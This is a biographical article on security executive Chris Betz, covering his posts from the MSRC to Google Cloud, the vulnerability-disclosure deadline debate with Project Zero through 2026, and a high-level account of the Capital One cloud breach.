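# Chris Betz: a security career from Microsoft to AWS and Google Cloud

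## Chris Betz's posts and what they involved

Chris Betz is an American security executive. Since June 2026 he has been Chief Information Security Officer (CISO) of Google Cloud, which rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. As CISO, he is responsible for protecting its information and computer systems. He held the same title at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's rival cloud business, from August 2023 until 2025. Amy Herzog took over from him in June 2025, and he joined Google that year. Before AWS he ran security at the bank Capital One and the telecommunications company CenturyLink. Earlier, he led the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives reports of flaws in Microsoft's products and coordinates the fixes.

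Betz joined Google as vice president of infrastructure security and later became CISO of Google Cloud. In an interview with Poireault (2026), *Google Cloud's New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*, he called the move "simply a title change" and said he had already led the Google Cloud CISO team for a year. He is responsible for the security of Google Cloud and the infrastructure underneath it, and now spends more time with customers.

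### The career in dates

| Organisation | Post | Dates | Standing of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | First post of the career | Years unknown | Order documented |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence and security work | Years unknown | Order documented |
| CBS Corporation | Head of information security | Until 2013 or earlier | Approximate |
| Microsoft | Head of the MSRC | About late 2013 to January 2015 or later | Approximate |
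| Apple | Senior post in product security | Some time between 2015 and September 2018 | Approximate |
| CenturyLink | Chief Security Officer | 18 September 2018 to early 2020 | Start documented, end approximate |
| Capital One | CISO | Early 2020 to 2023 | Approximate |
| AWS | CISO | August 2023 to 2025 | Documented |
| Google | Vice president of infrastructure security, then CISO of Google Cloud | 2025 to the present; CISO since June 2026 | Documented |

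The order of Betz's early posts is more certain than their dates. Lystn's *097 Security Needs to Be Easy to Use and Easy to Explain*, the listing for a podcast he recorded while at CenturyLink, gives the order, and Poireault also puts the Air Force before the NSA. The Microsoft dates are inferred. In *Introduction*, his first blog post as head of the MSRC, Betz mentioned that the group had just marked ten years of Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly release of security fixes. Those releases began in October 2003, so the post probably dates from late 2013.

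The year he left Microsoft is unknown. He was still speaking for the company in January 2015, when he objected to Google publishing a Windows 8.1 flaw before Microsoft had released its fix. Engadget's *Chris Betz* summarised the dispute at the time. He therefore left Microsoft, and spent his entire time at Apple, between January 2015 and September 2018.

Claims Journal's *After Data Hack, Capital One Brings in Goldman's Cyber Chief For Cleanup* (2020) reported on 5 May 2020 that Capital One had "recently" hired Betz from CenturyLink. Google Cloud introduced him as CISO on 15 June 2026, at the top of his *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2026). He still held the post on 24 November, the date of his interview with Zorz (2026), *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security and the future of the SOC*.

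### What a CISO does, and what a CSO adds

Much of a CISO's job is influencing people who work for somebody else. At AWS, Betz had leaders under him for security engineering, operations and assurance, which means showing auditors and customers that the protections work. He told an interviewer for AWS that he held these leaders to account through weekly, monthly and quarterly reviews, as AWS's product teams do. But the engineers who build the products make most of the decisions that create or remove risk, and they don't report to the CISO. Betz told AWS that the hardest part of the job was convincing each of them that security was part of their work too. His team's slogan was "If you have access, you have responsibility", and the team also tried to limit how many people had access.

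The other audience is the board, whose directors most often ask Betz whether the company is spending enough on security. He thinks this is a good question, but also a safe one for directors who don't know what else to ask. A board can tell in advance how large a financial risk it is taking, but Betz says security risk comes from small decisions by engineers across the company. Any of these decisions may do disproportionate damage, and there are few chances to test on a small scale first.

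A Chief Security Officer (CSO) is usually responsible for the physical security of buildings, equipment and staff as well as for information security. When Lumen, CenturyLink's successor, appointed a CSO in 2021, it listed physical security, emergency preparedness, fraud management and government security services alongside corporate cybersecurity (Lumen, 2021). CenturyLink also had a CISO, John Knies, whose duties all concerned information security. According to Cyber Security Summit, they included policy, system architecture, incident response, forensics and risk assessment.

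However, companies do not use the two titles consistently, and sometimes the difference is how much of the company each one covers. The panel in AWS's *Adapting Security Practices to the New Threat Landscape* (2025) included Steve Schmidt, CSO of all of Amazon, and Betz, CISO of AWS, one of Amazon's businesses.

### A vulnerability, from discovery to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. In October 2026, Betz and Popa (2026) published *Responding to core PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*, which advised customers about two critical vulnerabilities in the core of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The danger was remote code execution, in which an attacker sends data from elsewhere that makes a server run the attacker's instructions. The CVE numbers in the title are catalogue entries that identify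 each flaw.

An employee, an outside researcher, an automated scanner or an attacker may be the first to find a flaw. An honest finder reports it to whoever maintains the product. Because many reports are mistaken, engineers try to reproduce the flaw, often with a proof of concept, a small program that triggers it. Then they rank it by its severity, whether an outsider can reach the faulty code, and its blast radius, meaning how much else would suffer if that component failed or an attacker took it over. They then write a fix, test it for side effects and release it. If attackers learn of the flaw before a fix is available, it is a zero-day, and the defenders have to rely on workarounds.

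A released fix protects nobody until someone installs it. A company can both release and install fixes on its own servers, where the difficulty is mostly the volume of fixes. Betz says Google tracks every finding in one central system from discovery to resolution, sets target patching times for its product teams, and can reverse a patch that goes wrong. When a product runs on customers' machines, its maker doesn't control whether the fix is installed, and a flaw can stay open for years where nobody applies the update.

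### Who is responsible in a rented cloud

Cloud computing complicates the question of who installs what, because the customer's software runs on the provider's machines. Under the industry's shared responsibility model, the provider and the customer divide the security duties. AWS says the provider handles security *of* the cloud and the customer handles security *in* it. The provider looks after the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that keeps customers' systems separate. The customer decides who may log in, what data to store, which settings to use and how to write the application.

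If a shop keeps its invoices in cloud storage and an employee makes the folder public on the internet, the shop is at fault, because the storage is working as designed. If two shops rent virtual machines on the same physical computer, a bug in the software that separates them could let one shop read the other's memory. That error is the provider's, since the shop whose memory was read had no setting that would have prevented it.

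Who is responsible for updates also depends on the service. A customer who installs PHP on a bare rented virtual machine has to update it, but the provider normally handles the update if PHP is part of a finished service. This is one reason cloud companies publish advice about flaws in software they did not write.

The model defines who must act, but a customer's mistake can still expose thousands of people and embarrass the provider. Betz seems to have felt this at AWS, where he told the AWS interviewer that customers' own security was something "I worry desperately about". Amazon described his job as covering the data of AWS's customers and of those customers' own customers. He had previously worked for an AWS customer, Capital One. In AWS's *Attracting Customers with New Digital Experiences*, he recalled often noticing how much the bank's work relied on AWS.

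### Air Force, NSA and CBS

Little is public about Betz's first three posts. He told AWS that he found computer science and security in the Air Force. He told Poireault that he had joined because he wanted to serve and to do something that mattered on a global scale. He then went to the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. He worked there in intelligence and security, but no further details of that work are public.

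Betz's job at CBS, the broadcaster, is a little clearer because he described it when he introduced himself to Microsoft's customers. He led information security there, and he and his team put into practice the guidance that the MSRC published in its bulletins and advisories. They were on the receiving end of the process, where a company must decide how quickly to trust an outside fix on machines it needs every day. He also said he had used the MSRC's technical analysis as an "occasional security researcher" and found it accurate, though as its new head he had reason to speak well of it. He was about to run the Microsoft group whose instructions he had spent years following. Ten years later he made a similar move, from Capital One, an AWS customer, to AWS.

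### Apple

Betz went to Apple after Microsoft, and his role there is the hardest to determine. According to CenturyLink (2018), which had just hired him, he "led security for Apple products". ECN, a trade publication reporting the same appointment, added that he had led development for parts of Apple's operating systems. Both descriptions concern product security, which means building protection into what a company sells, whereas at CBS he had focused on the company's own network.

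The claim that Betz led it needs qualifying. According to Lawfare's *Ivan Krstić*, Krstić has headed Apple Security Engineering and Architecture, the group responsible for the security of all Apple products from end to end, since the group began. Krstić also spoke for Apple at Black Hat, a large security conference, in August 2016. MacRumors' *Full Video of Apple Engineer's Black Hat Security Talk Now Available* (2016) covered the talk and called him head of security engineering. He explained how three features that handle very sensitive data work, including iCloud Keychain, which carries a user's passwords between devices. He also announced Apple's new bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

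The two accounts could both be true if Betz led one part of product security, held a post above or beside Krstić's, or left before the group took its present form. But the broader claim comes from a press release in which a new employer introduced him, and no particular feature or fix at Apple has been publicly credited to him. It is safer to say that he had a senior role in the security of Apple's products than that he had sole charge of it. Whether he had any role in the bounty is unknown, though he came from a group at Microsoft that already ran one.

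### CenturyLink

CenturyLink appointed Betz its CSO on 18 September 2018. The company described itself as the second-largest American provider of communications to global enterprises, with customers in more than 60 countries. It put him in charge of corporate security, information security and the development of security products. ECN, drawing on his LinkedIn profile, also listed risk and compliance, physical security, government programmes and anti-fraud work. Product development was the unusual part of the job, because the executive who defended CenturyLink's network also helped make security services for the company to sell.

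His best-documented statement from those years promoted the kind of security services CenturyLink sold. In the company's news release *Managing to the Edge* (11 November 2019), Betz argued that few companies have the staff and budget to develop network security by themselves, so they should consider outside services and plan security together with the network "from the start". The release publicised a survey by the research firm International Data Group, in which organisations that had outsourced their security information and event management (software that gathers records from across a network and raises alerts) reported on average 32% less work for the staff who respond to threats. Among those using an outside firewall service, 97% reported some improvement.

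These figures deserve caution because CenturyLink commissioned the survey and sold the services in question, and the respondents were customers judging a purchase they had already made. The percentages also don't show whether spending the same money on more staff would have worked as well.

The release also offered buyers three tests, which are more useful than the percentages. A managed service should improve security, which it may not do for a company that already does the task well and would be better off building on its own expertise. It should reduce friction, because employees work around security that makes their jobs harder. It should also lower costs. Betz still held the first two ideas after he stopped selling managed services. At AWS he preferred to build what was unique to the business, such as protection for the servers that run customers' workloads, and to buy ordinary things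 like security software for laptops. He also told AWS that the best security is "seamlessly part of how people work". His advice is somewhat more credible because it stayed similar when he went from seller to buyer.

Two projects of the period came from Black Lotus Labs, CenturyLink's threat research unit. In September 2019, CenturyLink's *Machine Learning is Helping to Combat Cyberthreats* warned about tunnelling through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. An intruder can smuggle data out of a network by breaking it into fragments and hiding each one in the name of a site that the infected computer looks up. The lookups go to a server that the intruder controls, which collects the fragments. The method still works because many organisations never inspect this traffic.

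The other project, Rapid Threat Defense, became available on 27 February 2020. It automatically blocked threats for customers who had too many separate security systems to manage. Light Reading's *CenturyLink plugs the 'resource vortex' with automated security threat defense* reports that the lab tracked an average of 3.8 million distinct threats a month in the first half of 2019. Betz's job included product development, so he may well have had a part in the service, but Chris Smith, the vice president for global security services, explained it to the press.

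Betz had left CenturyLink for Capital One by early May 2020. The company was still called CenturyLink on 19 June, when Security Magazine published *Hugo Teufel Joins CenturyLink as Chief Privacy Officer* (2020), but by April 2021 it had become Lumen Technologies. A biography that calls Betz a former CSO of Lumen is therefore referring to his job at CenturyLink.

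## Handling vulnerability reports at Microsoft

Betz introduced himself as head of the MSRC on 25 October 2013 (Microsoft, 2013). He replaced Mike Reavey, who had moved to another security post at the company. The MSRC answered thousands of customer emails each year, and Betz said it protected a billion customers.

The best known of the programmes Betz inherited was Patch Tuesday, which Microsoft had introduced because customers wanted predictable timing. A company that knows the date can have staff ready to test the fixes and restart its machines. But a fix that misses one release usually has to wait four or five weeks for the next.

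The MSRC also ran a bug bounty, whose winners it had just announced, and the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which was expanding. Through MAPP, the MSRC tells makers of security software about flaws before the monthly release, so their products can protect customers sooner. MAPP had more than 100 members by 2025, according to Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025).

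### From report to release

Under the disclosure policy described in Microsoft (2011), a finder emailed the MSRC, where a case manager acknowledged the report and identified the product group that should handle it. The MSRC assessed the risk and worked with the finder to reproduce the flaw. While the product group wrote and tested a fix, the MSRC passed messages between the engineers and the finder. Finders who cooperated could expect public credit. A 2005 Microsoft presentation called for weekly contact.

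According to Redmond Channel Partner's *A Look at the Microsoft Security Response Center's Playbook* (2005), Microsoft checked that an update built and installed correctly, tested it in depth, and then tested it with other software. The IT department then tried it on Microsoft's own network. Microsoft's *Setting the standard for vulnerability response* also describes selected customers installing the update early to see whether it disrupts their work. The 2005 accounts predate Betz, so some of these stages may have changed by his time.

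The testing did not catch everything. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft no longer publishes advance notifications for its Patch Tuesdays* (2015) notes that Microsoft withdrew several patches during 2014, Betz's first full year in charge, some after they had reached customers. These failures are a reason to give engineers more time, although the time they already had did not prevent them.

Microsoft was also slow to fix some flaws. eWeek's *Google Disclosure of Windows 8.1 Flaw Raises Questions* (2015) described an Internet Explorer flaw reported to Microsoft on 11 November 2013 by HP's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The initiative published the flaw 191 days later, on 21 May 2014, and Microsoft released a fix 20 days after that. Publication may have sped up the fix, or it may have been nearly ready anyway.

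Microsoft's rules set no limit on such delays. In July 2010 the company had adopted coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and withholds the details until a fix is ready. Katie Moussouris of Microsoft explained in Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010) that finder and vendor should try to agree on a timeframe, and that complex cases might take longer.

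### Two flaws in Windows 8.1

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw it reported. If no fix was widely available by then, Google's system published the report automatically.

The dispute began with two privilege escalation flaws in Windows 8.1, which let someone who could already log in to a machine gain more power over it than their account allowed. The second flaw was in the service that sets up a user's files at login. The service starts with the user's limited rights but switches partway through to a powerful system account, and an attacker might be able to exploit whatever it creates after the switch. Google published code demonstrating each attack.

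| | First flaw | Second flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Google reported it to Microsoft | 30 September 2014 | 13 October 2014 |
| Google published it, on day 90 | 29 December 2014 | 11 January 2015 |
| Microsoft released a fix | 13 January 2015 (apparently) | 13 January 2015 |
| Days from report to fix | 105 | 92 |
| Days in public without a fix | 15 | 2 |

Naked Security's *Zero-day in Windows 8.1 disclosed by Google* (2015) gives 29 December, exactly 90 days after the report, for the first publication. eWeek and The Register's *DAMN YOU! Microsoft blasts Google over zero-day blabgasm* give 30 December. A Microsoft bulletin (2015) confirms the fix for the second flaw, and another that January appears to cover the first.

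Microsoft had first asked for more than two days. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses New Unpatched Windows 8.1 Privilege Escalation Flaw*, Microsoft told Google in November that it planned to fix the second flaw in February, and asked for an extension. February's Patch Tuesday fell on day 120. Google replied that the deadline was the same for all vendors and all kinds of bug. Microsoft then brought the fix forward to 13 January and asked Google to wait until then, but Google refused again. Google's refusal to move the deadline may have got customers their fix a month sooner. Betz did not mention the February plan when he complained about the two days.

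### Betz's argument for waiting

Betz replied on the day Google published the second flaw, in Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. He conceded that Google had kept to its announced timeline, but said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". His general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Disclosure rules should give attackers as little opportunity as possible to harm customers.
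2. The vast majority of customers take no action when a flaw becomes public. They rely on the vendor's update.
3. Customers who can protect themselves are still at greater risk, because they have to hear about the flaw in time and criminals can read the same details.
4. The time needed for a sound fix depends on the number of affected platforms, the complexity of the fix and what customers have built on the software. An online service may be much easier to update than a decade-old platform with tens of thousands of applications on it.
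5. Attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix is available, and very few afterwards. They attack flaws that become public before a fix more often.

Betz concluded that people who find vulnerabilities should work with the vendor and not publish details until customers have a fix. He added that Microsoft's own researchers found flaws in competitors' products, and that it would be wrong for them to impose a deadline and then publish the details.

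The second premise is hard to dispute for home users, who can't repair Windows themselves. The argument depends mostly on the fifth, and Betz gave no evidence for it beyond the words "we have found". He cited no dataset, period or numbers, and did not explain how Microsoft could know about attacks on "all software vendors".

Even if the pattern Betz described is real, publication may not be the cause. Some flaws become public because attackers are already using them, which raises the exploitation rate of public flaws even though publication didn't cause those attacks. Attacks on a secret flaw are also hard to notice, so "almost none" means almost none that anyone detected. Google had reported both flaws privately and waited 90 days before publishing them, so the relevant figure would be how often attackers exploit flaws published after a missed deadline, which Betz did not provide.

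A note under the post acknowledged that Microsoft made exceptions. It might issue an advisory about another company's unfixed flaw if the technical details were already public, if there was evidence of attacks, or if the vendor did not respond. Under the 2011 policy, Microsoft would issue an advisory over a vendor's silence only as a last resort, after trying several ways of making contact, and it kept details useful to attackers out of the advisories. These exceptions are consistent with Betz's argument, but none of them covers the case deadlines are meant for, in which a vendor responds but takes a year to fix the flaw.

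### Google's answer and the critics

Project Zero (2019) says Google's researchers had used the approach Betz favored, coordinated disclosure, for more than a decade, during which many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. Waiting is safe only if nobody else knows about the flaw, and Project Zero says attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws. During the 2015 dispute, team member Ben Hawkes said that users have a right to know the risks they face and to press the vendor for a faster fix.

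Project Zero responds to the criticism that its disclosures help criminals by saying that it usually publishes only one flaw in an exploit chain, the series of flaws an attacker must combine to take over a machine. It argues that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably have found a substitute for the published flaw. This is plausible for the two Windows flaws, which were useless without a way to log in, but less reassuring if an attacker already has the rest of the chain.

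Google (2015) also reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 Project Zero bugs within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 that had been both filed and fixed since 1 October 2014. These figures measure only how fast vendors worked. The second is also biased in the policy's favor, because Google published it in mid-February, when a bug filed after mid-November could be counted only if its vendor had fixed it in under 90 days.

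jericho wrote the angriest reply to Betz, *Microsoft's latest plea for CVD is as much propaganda as sincere*, on the blog of OSVDB, a public vulnerability database. The post called Betz's figure of two days "an outright lie", counting 15 days from the first flaw's publication. jericho later added a correction saying that Betz had meant the second flaw, but still wondered why Betz hadn't complained about the first, which was just as serious. One likely reason is that a figure of two days made Google look more unreasonable than 15 did.

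jericho also argued that if attackers exploit so few flaws before or after a fix, coordination can't matter much. This doesn't follow, since low exploitation is what Betz would expect if secrecy works. Other objections in the post hold up better. US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, normally gave vendors 45 days, half of what Google allowed. And Microsoft's own coordination had gaps. In its first advisory about another company's product, it reported a flaw in Google's Chrome browser that was really in WebKit, code that many other browsers shared, so their makers got no warning.

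jericho also accused Microsoft of favouritism. Betz had announced, days before his post, that the public would no longer get Microsoft's advance notices of what each Patch Tuesday would contain, but Premium customers and MAPP members would. jericho thought that giving some organisations details before other customers contradicted the idea of coordination. MAPP is easier to defend than the notices, because its members can use early details to protect ordinary customers.

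Other commentators also sided with Google, but less harshly. Robert Graham of Errata Security, whom SecurityWeek quoted, admitted that Google had an unfair advantage because its automated testing let it release a fix within 24 hours, but he thought Microsoft should learn to do the same. Martijn Grooten of Virus Bulletin sympathised with Microsoft over the two days but backed the deadline, because a rule without exceptions keeps out politics and personal connections.

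### How the deadline changed

Google published two more Windows flaws on 15 January, 90 days after reporting them (eWeek, *Google Project Zero Continues Its Microsoft Zero-Day Assault*, 2015). In February, it introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that named a release date within it, and stopped letting deadlines expire on weekends or US public holidays. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, says the grace period followed discussions with various vendors. Project Zero's example is a vendor whose monthly release was due two days after a deadline, a description that fits Microsoft, though Project Zero doesn't name it.

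Under the new rules, Google would have held back details of the second Windows flaw until Microsoft fixed it. The fix for the first flaw would have missed the grace period by a day. Betz had not persuaded Google to let vendors set the timetable, but a vendor that needed two more days, as Microsoft had, could now get them. The rule applied to everyone, which preserved what Grooten liked about the deadline.

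The grace period proved useful. Of 1,927 reports between its introduction and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238, about one in eight of the total, during the grace period. Google published the remaining 60 without a fix.

Google kept adjusting the policy. From 2021 it normally waited 30 days after a fix before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. In July 2025 it began a trial of naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often stalls between the company that writes it and the companies that build it into their products. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier said he had "mixed feelings" about the trial.

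### The dispute in 2026

By May 2026 Betz worked for Google, but the MSRC was still defending the position he had taken. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* condemned the release of six zero-days that it said nobody had reported to the company first. It called putting attack code for unfixed flaws into criminals' hands "never justifiable" and said Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and those who enabled their crimes.

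The releases came from a researcher known as Chaotic Eclipse or Nightmare Eclipse, who claimed to have contacted Microsoft first and received no answer. Their correspondence is private. CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Doubles Down on Opposition to Public Disclosure* (2026) reported that attackers used some of the flaws before Microsoft fixed them, and that the hint of legal action angered other researchers. Microsoft later withdrew the threat, according to IT之家's *微软让步，撤回对白帽黑客的法律威胁* (2026), a Chinese report that relied on another outlet. Kovacs's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (2026) reported that the researcher was still publishing in September, now openly as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former Microsoft employee.

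The attacks support Betz's warning about publishing before a fix. They are weaker evidence about deadlines because, by Microsoft's account, it had no time to prepare.

Meanwhile, AI had given critics a new reason to think 90 days was too long. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that in 90 days a developer could release a new AI model and somebody could use it to examine the same code. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, made a similar case on behalf of Project Zero on 13 November, arguing that AI makes attackers more likely to find a flaw while the vendor is still working on it. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding details after the fix no longer protects anyone. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, too many to negotiate over one by one.

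Project Zero's new rule is to publish every report on a fixed day, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. This is currently day 90, and will change to day 60 on 2 February 2027 and day 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has removed the grace period, so a flaw due for a fix on day 92 would again become public two days before the fix. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still allows rare exceptions where publication would cause widespread harm.

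Vendors told Google that a sudden change to the deadline could expose users while companies were still speeding up their work. They also feared that engineers would fix the bugs Project Zero reported ahead of more severe ones, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. Google responded by shortening the deadline in stages.

Three days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced shorter deadlines too. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives vendors 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic says different finders increasingly discover the same bugs. But it will agree to a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. This exception is close to Betz's fourth premise. Anthropic had also let some serious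 reports pass its old 90-day limit without publishing them.

Microsoft's recent releases offer a rough test of Betz's fifth premise. In October 2026 it fixed a record 1,413 flaws, including one in Windows that attackers were already using (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) counted about 1,090 the following month, only one of which was known to be exploited. These figures fit "almost none", though they cover only attacks that were detected.

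But Childs warned that fewer zero-day attacks did not mean fewer attacks. He thinks AI is better at using a fix to work out the original flaw than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose source code is secret, like most of Windows. If he is right, Betz's claim that attackers rarely use a flaw after it is fixed no longer holds, and installing fixes sooner would help Windows users more than a shorter deadline would.

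A 30-day deadline will be awkward for Patch Tuesday, because the releases are 28 or 35 days apart. Microsoft will usually have one regular release in which to fix a flaw, and sometimes none. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists two Windows reports that Microsoft fixed in 2026, one in 8 days and the other in 19. Both fixes were fast enough, but two reports are very little evidence. On 3 November the same tracker listed six reports that had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products.

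## Protecting a bank, then its cloud provider

Betz became CISO of Capital One in early 2020, while the bank was still dealing with one of the largest data thefts in American banking. On 29 July 2019, Capital One had announced that an intruder had copied information about roughly 106 million people, 6 million of them in Canada, from servers the bank rented from AWS. Most of the data came from credit card applications made between 2005 and 2019. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it included names, birth dates, incomes and credit scores, along with about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked account numbers.

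The intruder was Paige Thompson, who had worked for AWS as a systems engineer in 2015 and 2016. She wrote a tool that searched for misconfigured AWS accounts and used it to download data from more than 30 organisations. A jury convicted her in June 2022.

Capital One had moved its previous CISO, Michael Johnson, into an advisory post in November 2019. Mike Eason, an executive from its commercial bank, ran security while the company looked outside for a replacement. Banking Dive, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the security unit had high turnover before the breach and often exceeded its budget. If so, Betz inherited a staffing problem as well as a technical one, and more money alone was unlikely to solve it.

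### How the theft worked

Thompson got in through a firewall that Capital One ran itself. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing a source close to the investigation, identified it as ModSecurity, open-source software that inspects traffic to a website and blocks attacks. A configuration mistake let an outsider make the firewall send requests to internal systems that the outsider couldn't reach directly, a technique called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

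The internal system in this case was AWS's metadata service. Each virtual machine that a customer rents through EC2, AWS's server rental service, can request temporary credentials from a fixed local address, so programmers don't have to write passwords into their code. Only software on the machine can reach that address, and AWS had designed the service to respond without any further check. But the firewall ran on the machine, so Thompson could use it to obtain credentials that gave access to the stored data.

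| Step in the theft | Who controlled it | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall relayed an outsider's request | Capital One | A correct configuration |
| The metadata service returned credentials | AWS, which designed the service | A check that the firewall could not pass |
| The credentials gave access to customer data | Capital One, which set the permissions | Narrower permissions |
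| The data left the bank's systems | Capital One | Better detection and handling of alerts |

Under the shared responsibility model, Capital One was responsible for the firewall and the permissions. The dispute was over the metadata service. In a letter that Wyden's office published with *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger of SSRF. Their strongest evidence, reported in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, was that Google had built in mandatory protection in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017.

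AWS called the letter "baseless". Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's CSO, had already told Wyden that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He blamed the firewall and permissions that were probably broader than Capital One intended, and said an attacker who had got that far could have reached the data in other ways.

Schmidt was right that the theft began with the customer's mistake, but this doesn't answer the senators' complaint that AWS could have made such a mistake less dangerous, as its competitors had. AWS did so in November 2019, when its *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* introduced a second version of the metadata service. This version gives out credentials only to software that has first obtained a secret token. Software gets the token by sending a PUT request, which misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. By default, the reply carrying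 the token also expires after one step across the network, so it shouldn't get beyond the machine that asked for it.

AWS said the PUT requirement would stop the vast majority of attacks through misconfigured firewalls. It still described the first version as "fully secure" and left it on by default. Four years later, InfoQ (2023) reported that new types of EC2 server would support only the second version unless the customer re-enabled the first. Betz was AWS's CISO by then, though nothing public connects him with the decision.

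AWS also took on some work that was customers' responsibility under the model. SecureWorld reported that AWS had promised Wyden it would scan the public internet for problems with customers' firewalls.

No court decided who was to blame for the breach. More than 60 lawsuits followed it, many naming Amazon as well as Capital One. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020), a judge rejected most of the companies' arguments for dismissing the consumers' case. Capital One agreed in December 2021 to pay $190 million to settle it, and both companies denied liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) records that the court had not yet ruled on the companies' requests for judgment without a trial when the parties settled.

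### What the regulators required

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million on 6 August 2020, a few months after Betz arrived. The OCC (2020) said the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving much of its technology to the cloud, and had then been slow to correct the problems.

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) dates the first failure to around 2015. According to the order, the bank's internal auditors also missed numerous weaknesses, and the board didn't hold managers accountable for some of those the auditors did find. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

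The order required the board to appoint a compliance committee, made up mostly of outside directors, that would meet at least quarterly. The bank had 60 days to write an overall action plan and 90 days to submit detailed plans on particular subjects. The technical requirements matched the theft fairly closely:

- controls to protect the edge of the bank's network
- controls to identify and protect sensitive customer information
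- processes to prevent and detect unauthorised transfers of data out of the bank
- an inventory of its cloud security controls, with regular tests of whether they worked

Once the bank had submitted its risk plan, it also had to give the OCC's examiner a full risk assessment before making any major technology change. The Federal Reserve (2020), which supervises the bank's parent company, issued a separate order on risk management and cybersecurity but imposed no fine.

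Both orders ended while Betz was CISO or around the time he left. The OCC (2022) terminated its order on 31 August 2022, and the Federal Reserve (2023) ended its own on 5 July 2023, weeks before he started at AWS. Cybersecurity Dive quoted the OCC's conclusion that the bank's "safety and soundness" no longer required the order. Satisfying the regulators is good evidence that the bank had improved, but it doesn't measure how hard the bank had become to break into.

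Betz deserves some of the credit, because a CISO would normally run much of the technical work on the OCC's list, but it is unclear how much. Capital One had adopted four action plans before the order, and the OCC noted that repairs had already begun. Claims Journal reported in May 2020 that the bank had also hired Andy Ozment from Goldman Sachs as head of technology risk to help lead the cleanup. The board and the auditors were also responsible for parts of the order. When the Federal Reserve's order ended, Capital One did not answer Cybersecurity Dive's questions about what it had changed, so no particular repair can be traced to Betz.

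### From customer to provider

At AWS, Betz replaced CJ Moses, whom Amazon had promoted to CISO of the whole company. He was now responsible for securing the infrastructure and services he had relied on as a customer. In AWS's *The Business of Security*, he called the post "the absolute pinnacle of a security career". AWS's security team reported directly to the chief executive, who met the company's leaders every week to discuss security. Betz said he had heard about this meeting as a customer, but that it was different when other executives challenged him on whether his team was moving fast enough.

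His team also worked on products before their release. In CRN's *AWS CISO On Cybersecurity ‘Baked Into’ Chips, Security Services And Marketplace*, he said the team reviewed the security features of AWS's own processors and worked with the EC2 team on each new product.

Betz said that having been a customer made him look for ways to reduce complexity. In 2025 he promoted two features that do this. The first lets customers block all internet access to a private section of the cloud with one setting. Previously, they had to configure each service correctly. The second removes the root credentials, the most powerful login an account has, from an organisation's individual accounts. When someone needs that level of access, the organisation's owner issues a temporary credential for the task.

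Neither feature would have stopped the Capital One theft, since a website's firewall has to face the internet and Thompson used a server's credentials. But both let customers rule out a mistake they would otherwise have to remember to avoid. Product teams across AWS built them, and Betz did not claim to have invented them.

### Who shares the responsibility

Betz's slogan about access and responsibility follows from his view that breaches result from engineers' small decisions. He told AWS that a decision made five years earlier may suddenly cause serious damage. He said every product team at AWS was responsible for the security of what it delivered and covered security in its plans and weekly meetings.

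The Capital One theft fits this description well. The firewall setting and the permissions were both ordinary engineering choices, and getting either one right would have blocked Thompson's route to the data. The theft also supports the advice Betz gave other CISOs through AWS to "nail Zero Trust". Under Zero Trust, a system checks every request, even those from inside the network, whereas the original metadata service accepted internal requests without such a check.

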